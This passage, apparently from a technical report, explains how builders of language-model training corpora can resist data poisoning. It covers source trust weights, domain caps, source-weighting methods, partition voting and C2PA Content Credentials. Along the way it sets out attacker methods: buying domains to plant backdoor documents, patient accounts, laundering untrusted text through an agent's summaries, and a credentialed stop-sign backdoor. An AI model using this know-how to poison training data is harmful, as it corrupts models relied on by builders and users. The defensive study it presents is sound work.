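If the builder accepts at most c documents from each domain, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the corpus needs at least 250/c domains. At $10 a domain, a cap of 10 requires 25 domains, which cost $250, and a cap of 1 requires 250 domains, which cost $2,500. A cap alone therefore won't stop an attacker with a modest budget.

A cap on the number of documents per domain works better when combined with a low sampling weight. If new domains have a weight of 0.1 and a cap of 10, each supplies one document on average, so an attacker who wants 250 documents in the training data needs 250 domains instead of 25. Buying so many can also expose the attacker. If the 250 domains share a registrar, a server and a registration date, the dataset builder can treat them as one source and apply the cap to the whole group.

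The builder should count subdomains as part of their parent domain, since an owner can create any number of them for free. Blog hosts are an exception because they give each customer a subdomain. One cap for the whole host would discard most of the blogs on it, but a separate cap for each blog would let an attacker open hundreds of free ones. A reasonable compromise is to use both caps, with a much higher one for the host.

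A per-site cap doesn't stop comment spam, because an attacker can easily place 250 comments on 250 different websites. It would also discard nearly all of a site such as Wikipedia. If a very large site with many contributors publishes its edit history, the builder can instead limit the number of documents from each account.

### Reading one document four times

If an attacker gets 60 poisoned documents into a trusted source, and the builder samples each document four times, the model trains on poisoned text 240 times. That is close to the 250 poisoned documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but the 240 include only 60 different documents.

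Repeated documents are probably less effective for a backdoor than distinct ones. The 250 documents had almost nothing in common except the trigger, so the easiest way for the model to predict gibberish in a new document was to rely on the trigger. When a document repeats, the model can also predict the gibberish from the opening it has already seen. It may memorise 60 documents without learning to respond to the trigger in an unfamiliar prompt.

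An attacker who wants the model to memorise one particular text does better with exact copies, which added the most to memorisation in tests by Shilov and colleagues.

Lowering a source's weight from 4 to 1 cuts the number of exposures from 240 to 60, but the model still trains on all 60 documents. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 leaves only about six documents. Reducing a weight below 1 therefore probably protects against backdoors better than the same proportional reduction above 1.

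### A test with medical misinformation

Medical text shows how much a builder might gain by treating open and controlled sources differently. In January 2025, Alber and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, published a study of medical data poisoning in *Nature Medicine* that examined The Pile, an open training corpus. According to Amplyfi, a market intelligence company, 27.4% of the medical concepts in The Pile came from parts vulnerable to tampering, such as Common Crawl.

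The team used GPT-3.5 to write medical misinformation and put it into copies of the corpus. TechSpot reports that the team replaced 0.5% or 1% of the information on one of three medical topics. Models trained on these copies repeated misinformation about that topic and gave more harmful answers on unrelated medical subjects.

The team then lowered the share of misinformation to 0.001%. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that harmful completions still increased by 4.8%, while results on standard language benchmarks did not change. TechSpot reports that over 7% of the answers at this level contained incorrect information. The two figures probably measure different things, and the 7% is hard to interpret without the error rate of a clean model. The review also describes a filter that checked the models' answers against a database of medical facts. The filter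 caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, but about one in five of its warnings was a false alarm.

Suppose a builder gives the vulnerable parts a weight of 0.1 and leaves the rest at 1. Their share of the medical concepts falls from 27.4% to

0.0274 / (0.0274 + 0.726) ≈ 3.6%

The corpus loses about a quarter of its medical content, which the builder could replace by repeating journal articles. The same weight would remove most of the material on a subject that people discuss mainly on forums.

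### Learning weights from a small trusted set

All these weights depend on someone's judgement about the sources. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2019) instead calculates them from the data by comparing every source with a small set of examples that the builder has checked.

The comparison uses a number called the discrepancy. For any model, the builder can calculate the average error on source i and on the trusted set. The discrepancy dᵢ is the largest gap between these two averages across all models of the chosen type. If the source has the wrong labels, for example, some model will do well on the trusted set and badly on the source, so dᵢ will be large.

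The method then chooses the weights αᵢ that minimise

Σ αᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σ αᵢ²/mᵢ)

where mᵢ is the number of examples from source i, the weights add up to 1, and none is negative. The first term is small when most of the weight is on sources that resemble the trusted set. The second is small when each source has a weight in proportion to its size, so it discourages the method from relying on just a few examples. The builder sets the balance with λ, usually by trying several values and testing the results on the trusted set.

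In the solution, each example's weight falls linearly as its source's discrepancy rises, reaching zero at a cutoff that depends on λ. For three sources of 10,000 examples each, with discrepancies of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30, setting λ to 10 gives the sources 61%, 39% and 0% of the total weight. Setting λ to 100 gives them 39%, 38% and 23%.

Konstantinov and Lampert tested the method on simple classifiers. In one experiment, they trained models to tell positive from negative reviews of a product, using 100 trusted reviews of that product and 100 reviews of each of 956 other products. The method's average error was 28.9%, compared with 30.1% when training on the trusted reviews alone and 31.2% when weighting all the reviews equally.

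In another, they divided animal photographs among 59 sources and corrupted some of them in six ways, such as shuffling the labels or blurring the images. With 50 sources corrupted, the method did significantly better than training on all the data in 468 of 510 comparisons and significantly worse in none. Methods that took a median over the sources worked reasonably well only when fewer than half were corrupted.

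The method would be much less effective against a few poisoned documents in a large source. If a fraction ε of a source's examples are poisoned, they can change its average error and the discrepancy by at most ε times the largest possible error. For 250 documents among 10 million, that limit is 0.0025% of the largest possible error, too little to affect the weights much. The builder could treat each website as a separate source, so that an attacker's own site stands out, but the estimates for small sites would be noisy. For a language model, the builder would also need a rough substitute for the discrepancy, because nobody can search through every possible model.

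### Training with and without a source

*Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a more direct test of each source. The builder groups the untrusted data by origin, such as the sensor or user account that supplied it. For each group, the builder trains one model with it and one without it. If the model without the group does better on a trusted test set, the builder removes the group.

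A variation works without any trusted data. The builder uses half of each group for training and half for testing. To judge a group, the builder again trains one model with it and one without it, but leaves the group out of the test data so that its own poisoned examples can't distort the result. In a small simulation by Baracaldo and colleagues, removing the poison from training appeared to reduce accuracy from 82% to 78% when the test data still contained poison from the same source. Accuracy rose from 82% to 93% when that source was also removed from the test data.

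The main experiments simulated a network of ten honest devices and two that sent only poisoned data. Without a defence, the poison lowered accuracy by about 20%. The method began to help once the trusted set contained 120 examples, and with 280 it worked almost as well as knowing which devices were compromised. In a test where each device supplied 100 examples, it stopped helping when half or more of the devices were compromised. It also made mistakes when there was little poison. With 50 examples per device and a tenth of the devices compromised, it reduced accuracy from 85.8% to 83.4%, apparently because it discarded good data.

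Testing k groups takes at least k extra training runs. This is practical for dozens of sources if the models are small, as *The Common Pile v0.1* showed by training one on each source. Testing millions of websites separately would take too many runs, so a dataset builder would have to test them in large groups, where a small amount of poison is harder to notice.

A more serious problem is that the test measures loss of accuracy. Baracaldo and colleagues designed it to catch attackers who want to make a model useless. A backdoor like the one Hu and colleagues planted hardly affects benchmark scores, so a test like this would probably miss it.

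The team also assumed that attackers do not work together. If someone spreads 500 poisoned documents evenly over 250 domains, removing any one domain leaves 498, and the backdoor works just as well. The builder would have to guess which domains belong together before the test could show a difference.

### Splitting the data among many models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, offer a mathematical guarantee that does not depend on identifying bad sources. Their method trains many classifiers, which are models that choose among fixed labels:

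1. It computes a hash of every training example and uses the result to assign the example to one of k groups.
2. It trains a separate classifier on each group.
3. For each new input, all k classifiers vote, and the label with the most votes wins.

An added or deleted example affects only one group, so it can change only one vote. If the winning label has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the result cannot change as long as the attacker adds or deletes no more than

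ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂)/2⌋

examples. The brackets mean rounding down, and the exact formula has a small correction for ties. For example, if 1,000 of 1,200 classifiers read a handwritten digit as a seven and 104 read it as a nine, the result is safe against 448 added images. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data. The guarantee never covers more than k/2 changes, so strong protection requires many models, each with less data to learn from. The table shows results for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs.

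| Dataset | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Changes tolerated for at least half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

On CIFAR-10, using more models made both numbers worse, because models trained on 200 photographs each were too inaccurate to agree.

This makes the method impractical for large language models. To tolerate 250 added documents, a builder would need at least 500 models, and all 500 would have to agree. If they shared the 5.93 trillion tokens of Dolma 3's final mix, each would get about 12 billion, enough to train about 600 million parameters at the standard ratio of tokens to parameters. The builder would have to run 500 small models for every answer, and none would be as capable as one large model trained on all the data. Another problem is that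 the guarantee is for votes on a fixed list of labels. Language models can word the same answer in many ways, so counting votes for whole answers would rarely produce a clear winner.

A builder could protect against an attacker who controls whole websites by hashing each page's domain instead of the document. All the pages from one domain would then go to the same model, and the guarantee would depend on how many domains the attacker controls. If the attacker controls 25 domains, the minimum number of models would fall from 500 to 50, though every answer would still require unanimous agreement. Levine and Feizi did not test this version.

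The method is much better suited to a smaller job in the same pipeline, training the quality filter. The filter is a classifier with only a few labels, and an attacker who poisons its training data could get bad pages past it. Training 50 or 100 small filters on separate groups of examples and combining their votes takes little compute compared with pretraining.

### Bought domains, patient accounts and wrong labels

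Attackers can get around trust weights in an obvious way, by attacking the sources a builder trusts most. *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends collecting data only from trusted sources, but acknowledges that good data is scarce and that it is hard to make sure these sources are reliable. High weights also make such sources more useful to an attacker because, under the same cap, a domain with a weight of 4 supplies 40 times as many exposures as one with a weight of 0.1.

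An attacker can buy a reputable domain or break into it. If the attacker registers the domain after the owner lets it lapse, the new registration date will reveal the change. But if the attacker buys it directly from the owner, the original date usually stays the same, and privacy services often hide the owner's name. A break-in doesn't change the registration data. The builder can look for sudden changes in content, apply a cap even to trusted sites, and keep the highest weights for sources whose files the builder already holds and has reviewed, such as an archive of old books that doesn't need to be downloaded again.

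A patient attacker can defeat most signals based on age or reputation. They can make useful edits for two years, earn the trust of a site's moderators and only then begin adding false text. Nothing about the account would look wrong beforehand. A limit on how many documents one account can supply still works, because it doesn't depend on recognising the attacker. If the limit is 5, an attacker needs 50 accounts built up this way to supply 250 documents.

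Wrong labels are probably more common than either attack. A comment on a newspaper's website gets the newspaper's weight unless the extractor separates comments from articles, and a student's personal page on a university's website may get the university's weight. Text can also gain trust when a more trusted source repeats it, for example when a journalist quotes an anonymous forum post.

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) discusses this problem in the memory of AI agents, where a program stores text from earlier sessions and looks it up later. It cites work by Louck showing that an attacker can hide a text's untrusted origin by getting the agent to summarise it. A training pipeline has the same weakness if a language model rewrites web pages and the builder labels the results as in-house text. Fluent false claims often survive such rewriting, so the rewritten page should keep the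 original's trust weight. In the memory system that Karunanidhi tested, whoever adds a text can lower its trust level but cannot raise it above their own, a rule worth copying in training pipelines.

### Small sites and minority languages

A strict weight can remove good text along with the poison. Karunanidhi measured this by adding plainly worded false statements to an agent's memory. These statements made up 1.2% of the stored text and reduced the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%. The system ranked stored texts by relevance and subtracted a penalty from those that came from untrusted channels, but the original penalty was too small to make a measurable difference.

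In a version of the test where most untrusted text was harmless, a larger penalty on untrusted text raised accuracy from 32% to 70%. But when the correct information came from an untrusted channel, the same penalty removed all of it from the results, and accuracy fell to 4%. Karunanidhi proposes limiting how much of the result untrusted text can fill instead of penalising each item, but has not built such a system.

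Sampling by weight is gentler, because a weight of 0.1 keeps a tenth of the documents whatever else is in the corpus. But it can have a similar effect on a subject that only hobbyists write about. If the only good guide to repairing an old radio is on a forum, it has a one-in-ten chance of being included in the training data. The same applies to new websites with a single author. An attacker could also try to lower the weight of a rival's site by filling its comment section with spam. Giving only the comments a low weight prevents this and also protects the articles on many small blogs.

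Languages with little text online have more to lose and are also easier to attack. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker needs less text to make up a large share of such a language. Builders often make the problem worse by repeating the little text available. In the corpus described in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), sampling in proportion to size would have produced a mix with 91.1% English and 3.5% Japanese. The builders therefore gave their large collection of Japanese web pages a weight of 4, which also quadruples the exposures to any poisoned page in it.

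If forums with open posting supplied 40% of the text in a small language, giving them a weight of 0.1 would remove 36% of the training text in that language, compared with about 3% of the pages in the English-dominated crawl. The builder could make up the loss by repeating the remaining text about 1.6 times, but this would also repeat any poison in it.

One way to limit the damage is to set each language's share of the corpus first and apply trust weights only within it. Text from a moderated Swahili news site then replaces text from an open Swahili forum, and Swahili does not lose any of its share to English. The method of Konstantinov and Lampert needs a similar adjustment, because unpoisoned Swahili text looks very different from an English trusted set. The builder should compare Swahili text with trusted examples in Swahili.

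Lists of unreliable websites are less useful for languages other than English. Loth and colleagues note that most domains in their data are English-language outlets, and that a domain's absence from the list does not mean it is reliable. For these other languages, the builder will probably need people who read the language and know which sites have working moderation. Checking the few hundred largest sites by hand is realistic in a small language, because those sites often supply most of its text.

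## Checking the Content Credentials of an item

A trust weight applies to a whole website or account because a builder usually can't tell where a particular file came from. Some files now come with a Content Credential, a signed statement of which camera or software produced the file and what happened to it before then. The statement is normally stored inside the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes the specification for Content Credentials. Most of it concerns images, video and audio, but it has also covered plain text since version 2.3.

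### The parts of a credential

The technical name for a Content Credential is a manifest. According to version 2.3 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), a manifest consists of assertions, a claim and a claim signature. Assertions are statements about the file, such as the camera model, the edits made or a hash of the image. The claim lists the assertions with a hash of each one, and the claim signature is a digital signature over the claim.

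These hashes make it hard to change one part without creating a mismatch elsewhere. If someone swaps the picture, it no longer matches the hash in the assertions. If they update that hash, the assertion no longer matches the claim. If they update the claim too, the signature check fails, and they can't make a new signature without the signer's private key. They can still delete the whole manifest or replace it with one from a different signer.

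The signer doesn't vouch for everything in the manifest. The claim divides assertions into "created" ones, which the specification attributes to the signer, and "gathered" ones, which came from somewhere else, such as a description typed in by a user. For a gathered assertion, the signature shows only that nobody has changed it since signing. The signer also isn't responsible for the accuracy of ordinary metadata elsewhere in the file, such as a photo's GPS position, even if the hash covers it.

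When someone edits a signed file, the editing software adds a new manifest and normally keeps the old one. The new manifest contains an ingredient assertion, which identifies the earlier file and refers to its manifest. A collage of three signed photos can have three ingredients, each with its own history.

### Whose signature it is

A validator checks the signature with the signer's public key, which it gets from an X.509 certificate in the manifest. The certificate's issuer confirms that the key belongs to a named holder. Websites use the same kind of certificate for secure connections. C2PA (2025) says it preferred existing standards like X.509 to new ones.

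Anyone can make a certificate with any name on it, so the validator also checks that the certificate's issuer, or another issuer that vouches for it, is on a trust list. C2PA maintains one list of issuers that certify cameras and software, and another for time-stamping services. A builder can add other lists, for example to accept a camera maker that issues its own certificates.

Since version 2.0 of the C2PA specification, released in January 2024, the signer has been hardware or software, not a person. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains that the signature comes from the vendor of the product that made the claim. A photo-editing program's signature therefore does not identify the person who used it. A builder who gives the program a high trust weight gives that weight to all its users, including any attackers. People and organisations can add an identity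 assertion, which shows that they control a particular digital identity and describes their part in making the file. If a newspaper adds one, the builder has a much better basis for setting a trust weight.

The result also depends on which trust list the builder uses. C2PA planned to freeze its earlier Interim Trust List on 1 January 2026. According to Quinn (2025), anything signed while a certificate on that list was valid will remain valid under the older rules. A photograph from 2024 may therefore pass against the old list but fail against the new one, so a pipeline should save the list's name and version with each result.

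### Linking the record to the file

Each standard manifest contains one hard binding, which consists of one or more cryptographic hashes of the file or parts of it. The hash can't cover the manifest, because adding the hash to the manifest would then change the hash. In a JPEG file, the manifest comes before the image data, and the software skips it when hashing and records where the gap starts and ends. C2PA recommends only one gap where possible, because someone could insert data into extra gaps without changing the hash.

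A hard binding fails if a website resizes or recompresses the image, and many websites also delete the manifest. A soft binding, which is either a fingerprint calculated from the image or an invisible watermark in it, is meant to survive such changes. A crawler can use it to search for the missing manifest in a manifest repository, an online store of manifests.

Suppose the crawler has an 800-pixel copy of a photograph with no metadata, and the copy's fingerprint leads to the manifest of the full-size original. The copy won't match the hash in that manifest. The fingerprint match shows that the copy resembles a signed photograph, but an attacker might have altered the copy without changing its fingerprint much. The specification forbids using a soft binding as a hard one for this kind of reason. If the original is still online, the builder can download it, validate it and train on it instead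 of the copy.

Alternatively, the website's image software could sign the smaller copy and list the original as an ingredient. The resized file would still not match the hash in a dataset's list, but its credential could show which signed photo it came from and who resized it.

### From the camera to the crawler

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports Content Credentials. The camera records its model, a thumbnail, the location and a hash of the image, then signs the claim. The photographer then crops and brightens the image in an editor. The editor lists these actions in a new manifest, adds the camera's manifest as an ingredient, hashes the finished image and signs.

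To protect a witness, the photographer also has the editor remove the location from the camera's manifest, which C2PA calls redaction. The new claim must declare the redaction and identify the removed assertion so that a validator doesn't treat the missing data as tampering. Software may not redact the list of actions or the hard binding.

A newspaper publishes the file unchanged, and a crawler downloads it. The crawler's validator then works through these checks, in the order of the specification:

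1. It looks for a manifest in the file, or for a link to one stored elsewhere. The file contains two manifests, and the last one, from the editor, is the active manifest that describes the current image.
2. It verifies the editor's signature on the claim and checks that the editor's certificate leads to an issuer on the trust list.
3. It checks the time-stamp, which an independent service added when the editor signed.
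4. It checks whether the issuer has revoked the certificate, for example because somebody stole the key. The editor may have saved an answer to this question in the manifest when it signed, which spares the crawler an online request.
5. It hashes each assertion and compares the result with the claim.
6. It checks the ingredient, including the camera's signature and the declared redaction.
7. It hashes the image, leaving out the declared gap, and compares the result with the hard binding.

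The builder should run these checks on the original download, because a recompressed copy would fail the last one.

| Failed check | What the failure means |
|---|---|
| Manifest | Nobody signed the file, or software later removed the record. Neither is evidence of an attack. |
| Signature | Someone changed the claim after signing, or the manifest is damaged. |
| Certificate | The crawler has no reason to believe the name on the certificate, even if the signature is mathematically correct. |
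| Time-stamp | Nobody can confirm when the signer signed, and the credential stops being valid when the certificate expires. |
| Revocation | The issuer no longer stands behind the certificate. A trusted time-stamp can show that a signature came before the revocation. |
| Assertions | Someone altered or removed a statement without declaring it. |
| Ingredients | The earlier history is unreliable, although the editor's record of the current image may still be sound. |
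| Content hash | The image differs from the one the editor signed. A harmlessly resized copy fails in the same way as a swapped image. |

A time-stamp can also help against poisoning. It covers a signature, which covers the image's hash, so the image must have existed by that time. If a builder finds a file today with a trusted time-stamp from 2024, the file can't come from a campaign that began in 2026. Until now, only an old crawl could show this. The time-stamp doesn't show when someone took the picture, which may have been years earlier. C2PA notes in its implementation guidance that if the camera was offline, software can add the time-stamp later.

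The check on the ingredient is weaker than the check on the current image. The crawler can verify that the camera signed its manifest, but it doesn't have the uncropped photograph, so it can't compare it with the camera's hash. The editor could make that comparison when it opened the file, and the crawler has to rely on the result the editor recorded. The crawler also can't tell from the signatures whether cropping and brightening were the only changes. Version 2.3 recommends that the signer state whether the list of actions is complete, but a validator can't confirm that statement from the finished image.

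### What a valid credential proves

Passing every check shows that the holder of a certificate the crawler accepts signed this history for these bytes, no later than the time on the time-stamp. It also shows that nobody has since changed the history or the hashed parts of the file. Both conclusions assume that nobody stole the signing key or exploited a flaw in the camera or software. In the example, the history signed by the named editor lists cropping and brightening of a photograph from the named camera.

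The history recorded in an image's Content Credentials may be false or incomplete, and even a true history doesn't make the image safe to train on. Under C2PA's principles, which the specification quotes, a validator should establish only that the assertions belong to the file and are "correctly formed, and free from tampering", and leave judgements about the provenance data to others.

An attacker can therefore make a poisoned image with a valid credential. Suppose the attacker wants an image-recognition model to mistake any stop sign with a yellow sticker for a speed limit sign. They put a yellow sticker on a real stop sign, photograph it with a credentialed camera, and post the picture with the caption "speed limit sign". They repeat this with other stop signs. Each photograph passes every check, and everything the camera recorded about it is true. A model trained on enough of these pairs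 could learn the backdoor.

The false caption is on the web page, outside the signed file, so the credential doesn't cover it. Moving the caption into the file wouldn't help much. If the camera or editor recorded it as a gathered assertion, a valid signature would show that nobody had changed it since it was signed, but the caption would still be false.

An attacker who needs changes too subtle to make with a sticker could use an editor and let it record that the picture was edited, as it would for countless harmless photos. They could also display an altered image on a screen and photograph that. Sony has tried to address the second method with Camera Verify, a service it opened to individual photographers on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service*. The camera saves depth data with the photo to show that the subject was a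 real object and not a screen (Digitec, *Sony launches authenticity proof for photos*). This wouldn't stop the stop sign attack, because the sign and the sticker are real objects.

A credential is more useful against someone who takes over a trusted source. An attacker who buys an expired domain and replaces its pictures can't sign the new ones with the former owner's key. A builder who knows that a newspaper has always signed its photographs under its own identity will notice when the signatures stop or the identity changes.

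### Credentials for text

People who build text corpora have had fewer credentials to check. C2PA added support for formats such as EPUB and Word in November 2023, but version 2.3 was the first to support embedding manifests in unstructured text files. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* implements the three methods defined in version 2.4. Encypher, which sells signing services, helped write C2PA's text specification.

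| Type of text | Where the manifest goes | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | In invisible characters at the end of the text | Plain text that people copy and paste |
| Structured | In a marked block inside a comment or the document's opening metadata, as a link or as encoded data | Source code, Markdown, XML and configuration files |
| HTML | In the page's head, as encoded data or as a link | Web pages |

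The method for unstructured text uses variation selectors, Unicode characters that normally choose between forms of the preceding character, such as two versions of an emoji. Unicode has 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so software can encode a manifest as a string of invisible characters. A short marker at the start lets a validator find the string.

These strings are long. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for web text, 16 of the selectors take three bytes each and the other 240 take four. If all byte values are about equally common, a manifest of 3,500 bytes becomes

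3,500 × (16 × 3 + 240 × 4) / 256 ≈ 13,800 bytes

A 500-word English article takes up about 3,000 bytes, so the invisible manifest would be more than four times as long as the article. If a builder leaves it in, a tokenizer that splits unfamiliar characters into bytes could produce thousands of useless tokens, and a filter might reject a good article for containing too many symbols. The builder should validate the manifest and then delete it. Attackers can also hide other data in variation selectors, the invisible characters that encode the manifest, so it makes sense to delete any long run of them. The builder should keep single selectors, because emoji and some Chinese characters need them.

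The documentation for another library, *c2pa_unstructured_text*, notes that the specification reserves this method for cases where no other will work. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) brought the method to the attention of the Unicode Technical Committee, which oversees the characters, but did not recommend a response.

For code, the structured method is easier to see and remove. *c2pa-structured-text* lists comment styles for Python, JavaScript, SQL and many other languages. In Python, the comment starts with a hash sign and contains the manifest between a "BEGIN C2PA MANIFEST" marker and a matching "END" marker. The hard binding covers the rest of the file. If the block contains only a link, the crawler should download and store the manifest immediately, because someone who later buys the linked domain could supply a new manifest for the same code, with a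 different signer and history.

A web page may have only one HTML manifest, and a validator reports an error if it finds more. The manifest's hash covers the page as the server sent it, including menus and comments. This causes two difficulties for a corpus builder.

Text extraction removes the head of the page and most of the markup, so nobody can check the hash against the extracted text. The dataset builder therefore has to validate the page before extraction and save the result in the document's record, along with the raw bytes. From then on, the link between the signed page and the training text depends on the builder's own records.

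Second, a website that signs its pages automatically will sign whatever is on them. If a stranger posts false text under a newspaper article and the server then signs the page, the comment has the newspaper's valid signature. A page's credential therefore shouldn't raise the trust weight of its comments. The server also needs to sign a page again on every visit if it inserts a new advertisement or the current number of comments each time.

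### Web archives and newer versions

Web crawls such as Common Crawl store pages in WARC files, a standard format for web archives, so one manifest per archive would be convenient. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification omits WARC from both its list of embeddable formats and its appendix on embedding, although some other lists of supported formats include it. Some software adds manifests to WARC files, but it follows a proposal, so other validators may not find them. C2PA released version 2.5 on 9 October 2026, and a builder should check its embedding appendix for a WARC method before relying on one.

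C2PA's lack of a method for WARC files doesn't affect the credentials of individual items inside them. A WARC file normally stores each response as the server sent it, so a signed photo or web page keeps its manifest, and the stored response headers keep any link to an external manifest. If the crawler cuts off a long file, though, that file will fail the hash check.

Pipelines should record the version of the validator too. Under C2PA's rules, a validator may ignore parts of a manifest that it doesn't support and process the rest. A validator written for version 2.3 of the specification may not recognise the HTML and structured-text methods in 2.4, and would then treat signed pages as unsigned.

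### Fields a pipeline can use

A validator can turn each manifest into a few fields that later stages can search and filter.

| Field | Possible use | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Digital source type | Excluding or limiting AI-generated items | A missing value doesn't show that a human made the item |
| Signer and trust list | Grouping items by the product that signed them | The signer is usually a product with many users |
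| Identity assertion | Giving a known publisher a higher trust weight | The publisher may have signed someone else's text |
| Actions and ingredients | Finding edited versions of the same original | The history may be incomplete |
| Time-stamp | Showing that an item predates a known attack | Many items have none |
| Training and data mining | Following the owner's wishes | It states permission, not safety |

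The digital source type describes how the content was made. AI image generators that support Content Credentials can use it to label their output, so a builder can find and remove those images. This works against an attacker who generates thousands of images with one of these generators and publishes them unchanged, but an attacker who knows about the labels can delete the manifests.

Ingredients could improve deduplication. If two similar photographs have the same signed original as an ingredient, the builder can group them without comparing pixels. If one of them is the original, the builder can keep it and discard the edited copy, which is more reliable than keeping one at random.

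The training-and-data-mining assertion lets an owner say whether others may use an item to train AI. C2PA removed it from the core specification in version 2.0. Slides from C2PA (2024) list it as an extension of the Creator Assertions Working Group, since renamed the Coalition for Creator Claims and Attribution. A builder may have good legal and ethical reasons to follow the owner's choice, but doing so won't keep out an attacker, who will grant permission for any image they want in a training corpus.

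A filter that accepts only items with explicit permission can therefore greatly increase the share of poisoned items. Suppose a collection contains 10 million honest images and 1,000 poisoned ones. If owners grant permission for 1% of the honest images and attackers grant it for all the poisoned ones, the filter keeps 100,000 honest images and 1,000 poisoned ones, so the poisoned share rises from 0.01% to about 1%.

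## Where Content Credentials fail and how to treat unsigned data

A builder can check a credential only if it is still attached when the crawler downloads the file. Social media platforms usually remove credentials, so a missing one shows very little about where a file came from. A valid credential does not prove that an image is real, because researchers have put valid signatures on fake images. Forged signatures damage a training corpus most when the builder samples signed data more often, and missing ones when the builder drops unsigned data.

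### How often credentials survive an upload

Washington Post reporters made a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). They confirmed that the clip's credential named OpenAI and described the video as AI-generated, then posted it to eight social platforms with the default settings. None of the platforms kept the credential or let users see it. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was altered or synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to open. Google, which owns YouTube, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, are both on C2PA's steering committee. A Google spokesperson told the newspaper that adoption would take time.

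A larger test followed in September 2026, a month after the EU's AI Act began requiring generative AI providers to put machine-readable marks in their systems' output. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made 17 images and videos with ten popular AI tools, six of which attached a credential the team could verify. The team uploaded the files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube (59 uploads in all) and checked a day later whether the platform had labelled them as AI-generated.

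| Platform | Uploads | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 17 | 14 (82%) |
| YouTube | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| TikTok | 17 | 10 (59%) |
| X | 17 | 7 (41%) |

The platforms labelled 61% of the uploads, although 15 of the 17 files carried a detectable signal. OpenAI's files had a credential, other metadata and an invisible watermark, but neither TikTok nor YouTube labelled them.

A label on a web page is also separate from the media file. When the team downloaded its own posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those Google's and OpenAI's detection tools could still find. TikTok consistently wrote its own AI labels into the files as credentials, and YouTube added credentials to some. A crawler that saves only the image or video will therefore usually get neither the original credential nor the platform's label.

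Saving the label from the page helps only a little. In a sample of posts about subjects such as floods, wars and elections, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the platform had labeled only 33% of the deepfakes they identified.

Platforms remove credentials from both legitimate and malicious uploads. A newspaper's photograph may keep its credential on the newspaper's site but lose it on Instagram, so a dataset builder who wants signed files should download them from the publisher.

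### How much of a crawl is signed

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much of a web crawl or large image dataset carries a valid credential. The share is probably small. C2PA released its first specification in December 2021, when LAION-400M's images were already online, and the first camera with built-in credentials went on sale in October 2023. Signed plain text must be even rarer, since C2PA only added support for it in January 2026.

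A builder can estimate the share of signed images in a new crawl by checking a random sample of the raw files. If 1% of images are signed, a sample of 10,000 will contain about 100 of them, enough to estimate the share to within about 10% of its value. The sample has to come from the original downloads, because recompressed copies fail the check.

Four counts are worth keeping separate: files that contain a manifest, files that match their hash, files with a certificate from an accepted issuer, and files that declare that AI made them. The last group could be most of the signed files. By mid-2026, C2PA's conformance programme had certified ChatGPT's image generator, Google's Gemini and Google's Pixel phones, but no dedicated camera. A builder who uses only C2PA's main trust list may therefore accept an image from ChatGPT but treat a signed photograph from a Canon camera as unsigned.

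The AI Act will probably increase the share of AI output among signed files. It gave AI systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, and it has no similar rule for photographs. A builder who gives signed images more weight without reading their credentials could mainly be increasing the share of AI-generated pictures in training.

### Valid signatures on fake images

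Nikon released firmware on 27 August 2025 that let its Z6III camera sign photographs. Within days a user, Adam Horshack, found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could combine a signed photo with an unsigned one and produce a signed result. Nikon suspended the signing service on 5 September, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* reproduces a later email in which Nikon told users it would revoke every certificate it had issued.

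Neither step stopped the forgeries. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the suspension only prevented new users from installing a certificate, so owners who already had one could keep signing. Horshack got the camera to sign an exact copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. Online validators still accepted images from cameras whose certificates Nikon had revoked.

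The validators were following C2PA's rules. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification do not require validators to check for revoked certificates. C2PA made the check optional to protect privacy, because the only method it allows is an online query to the issuer about a particular certificate, which can reveal that somebody is looking at a file from that signer. The team argues that a published list of all revoked certificates, which the specification forbids, would protect privacy better.

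This is a serious flaw for a newspaper reader who relies on a validator's green tick, but a corpus builder can mostly avoid it by checking for revocation separately. The privacy risk is small, because a pipeline can check each certificate once, and the query doesn't reveal what any particular person is reading. The builder should repeat the check shortly before training. A response that the camera saved when it signed the photo can't show whether the certificate was revoked later.

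A trusted time-stamp normally keeps a signature valid if it was made before the issuer revoked the certificate. This makes sense when somebody steals a key on a known date, but Nikon's firmware had the fault from its release, so forgeries can also predate the revocation. The safest response is to treat everything signed with the revoked certificates as unsigned.

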